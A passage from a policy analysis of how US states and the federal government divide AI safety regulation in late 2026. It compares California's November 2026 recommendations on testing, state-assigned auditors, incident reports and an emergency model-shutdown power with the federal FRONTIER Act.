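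The other two speakers on the December panel divided state and federal responsibilities differently. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, thought states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But because Congress hasn't acted, he plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require safety protocols and incident reports. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct contradictions.

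Butler's approach seems the most promising for frontier safety. A national law as strict as the strictest state's would leave states little reason to add their own rules, reducing duplication without a broad ban on state action. However, it depends on Congress, which is slow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see California's law partly as an experiment that can provide evidence for federal policy, and a strict national ban on state rules would end such experiments.

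California uses preemption itself, incidentally. SB 53 stops the state's own cities and counties from adopting conflicting rules.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

While Congress debated, California moved back towards SB 1047. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including outside evaluators at AI companies and a way to shut models down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that some of these measures had been in the bill he vetoed. Rob Reich of Stanford University, one of the four experts who advised on the resulting report, had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

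The Government Operations Agency dated the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. It has no legal force. As of early December, all its main proposals still needed legislation:

| Recommendation | California law now | Closest federal measure |
|---|---|---|
| State safety standards that refer to national and international ones | Companies describe their own approach | The FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks; not passed |
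| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | No mandate | CAISI's voluntary tests |
| Licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by the state | Companies choose their auditors; voluntary designation and a registry are on the way | The FRONTIER Act would license independent assessors; not passed |
| Reports of critical safety incidents within 48 hours | 15 days in most cases | The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports; not passed |
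| Power to order an emergency shutdown | None | The FRONTIER Act would give this to the commerce secretary; not passed |
| Limits on using AI to develop AI, and disclosure of the computing power involved | None | Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audits; no full text |

Newsom has told agencies to speed up the designation scheme and the registry, so both may be in place before their statutory deadlines of 2028 and 2029. The recommendations would go further. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR staff member who told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Having the state assign the audits would reduce that pressure.

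At present, the proposals mostly complement federal efforts. CAISI tests some models, usually near the end of training and only when companies agree. California would require testing throughout, and the organizations doing it would have to give the state their unredacted findings. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes the aim as closing a federal oversight "gap".

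If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer might need two assessors, one with a federal licence and one with a California licence, to read the same files. The July text would preempt California's requirement. If the Act instead set a floor that states could exceed, the requirement might survive, and the developer would pay for two assessments unless the two governments accepted each other's licences. California's plan to refer to national standards would help with this overlap, much as SB 1047's consistency clause would have.

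The proposed shutdown power has the most potential for conflict. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order when the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate what had gone wrong.

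The federal bill includes a similar power, but developers would have to wait longer to challenge an order in court. A developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing on a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, but except for constitutional claims, it couldn't go to court until the department issued a final order. In a real emergency the two powers would rarely conflict, because obeying one shutdown order would usually mean obeying the other.

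A clash is more likely when the federal government wants the model to keep running. Suppose the example company's model helps defend military networks and California orders it to shut down everywhere. The company would have to break either its federal contract or the state order. SB 1047 handled such conflicts by lifting the state duty only for the contracted use. A shutdown law would need a similar clause. Preferably, it would also require consultation with federal officials before the order takes effect, if there is time.

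State legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign or veto them.
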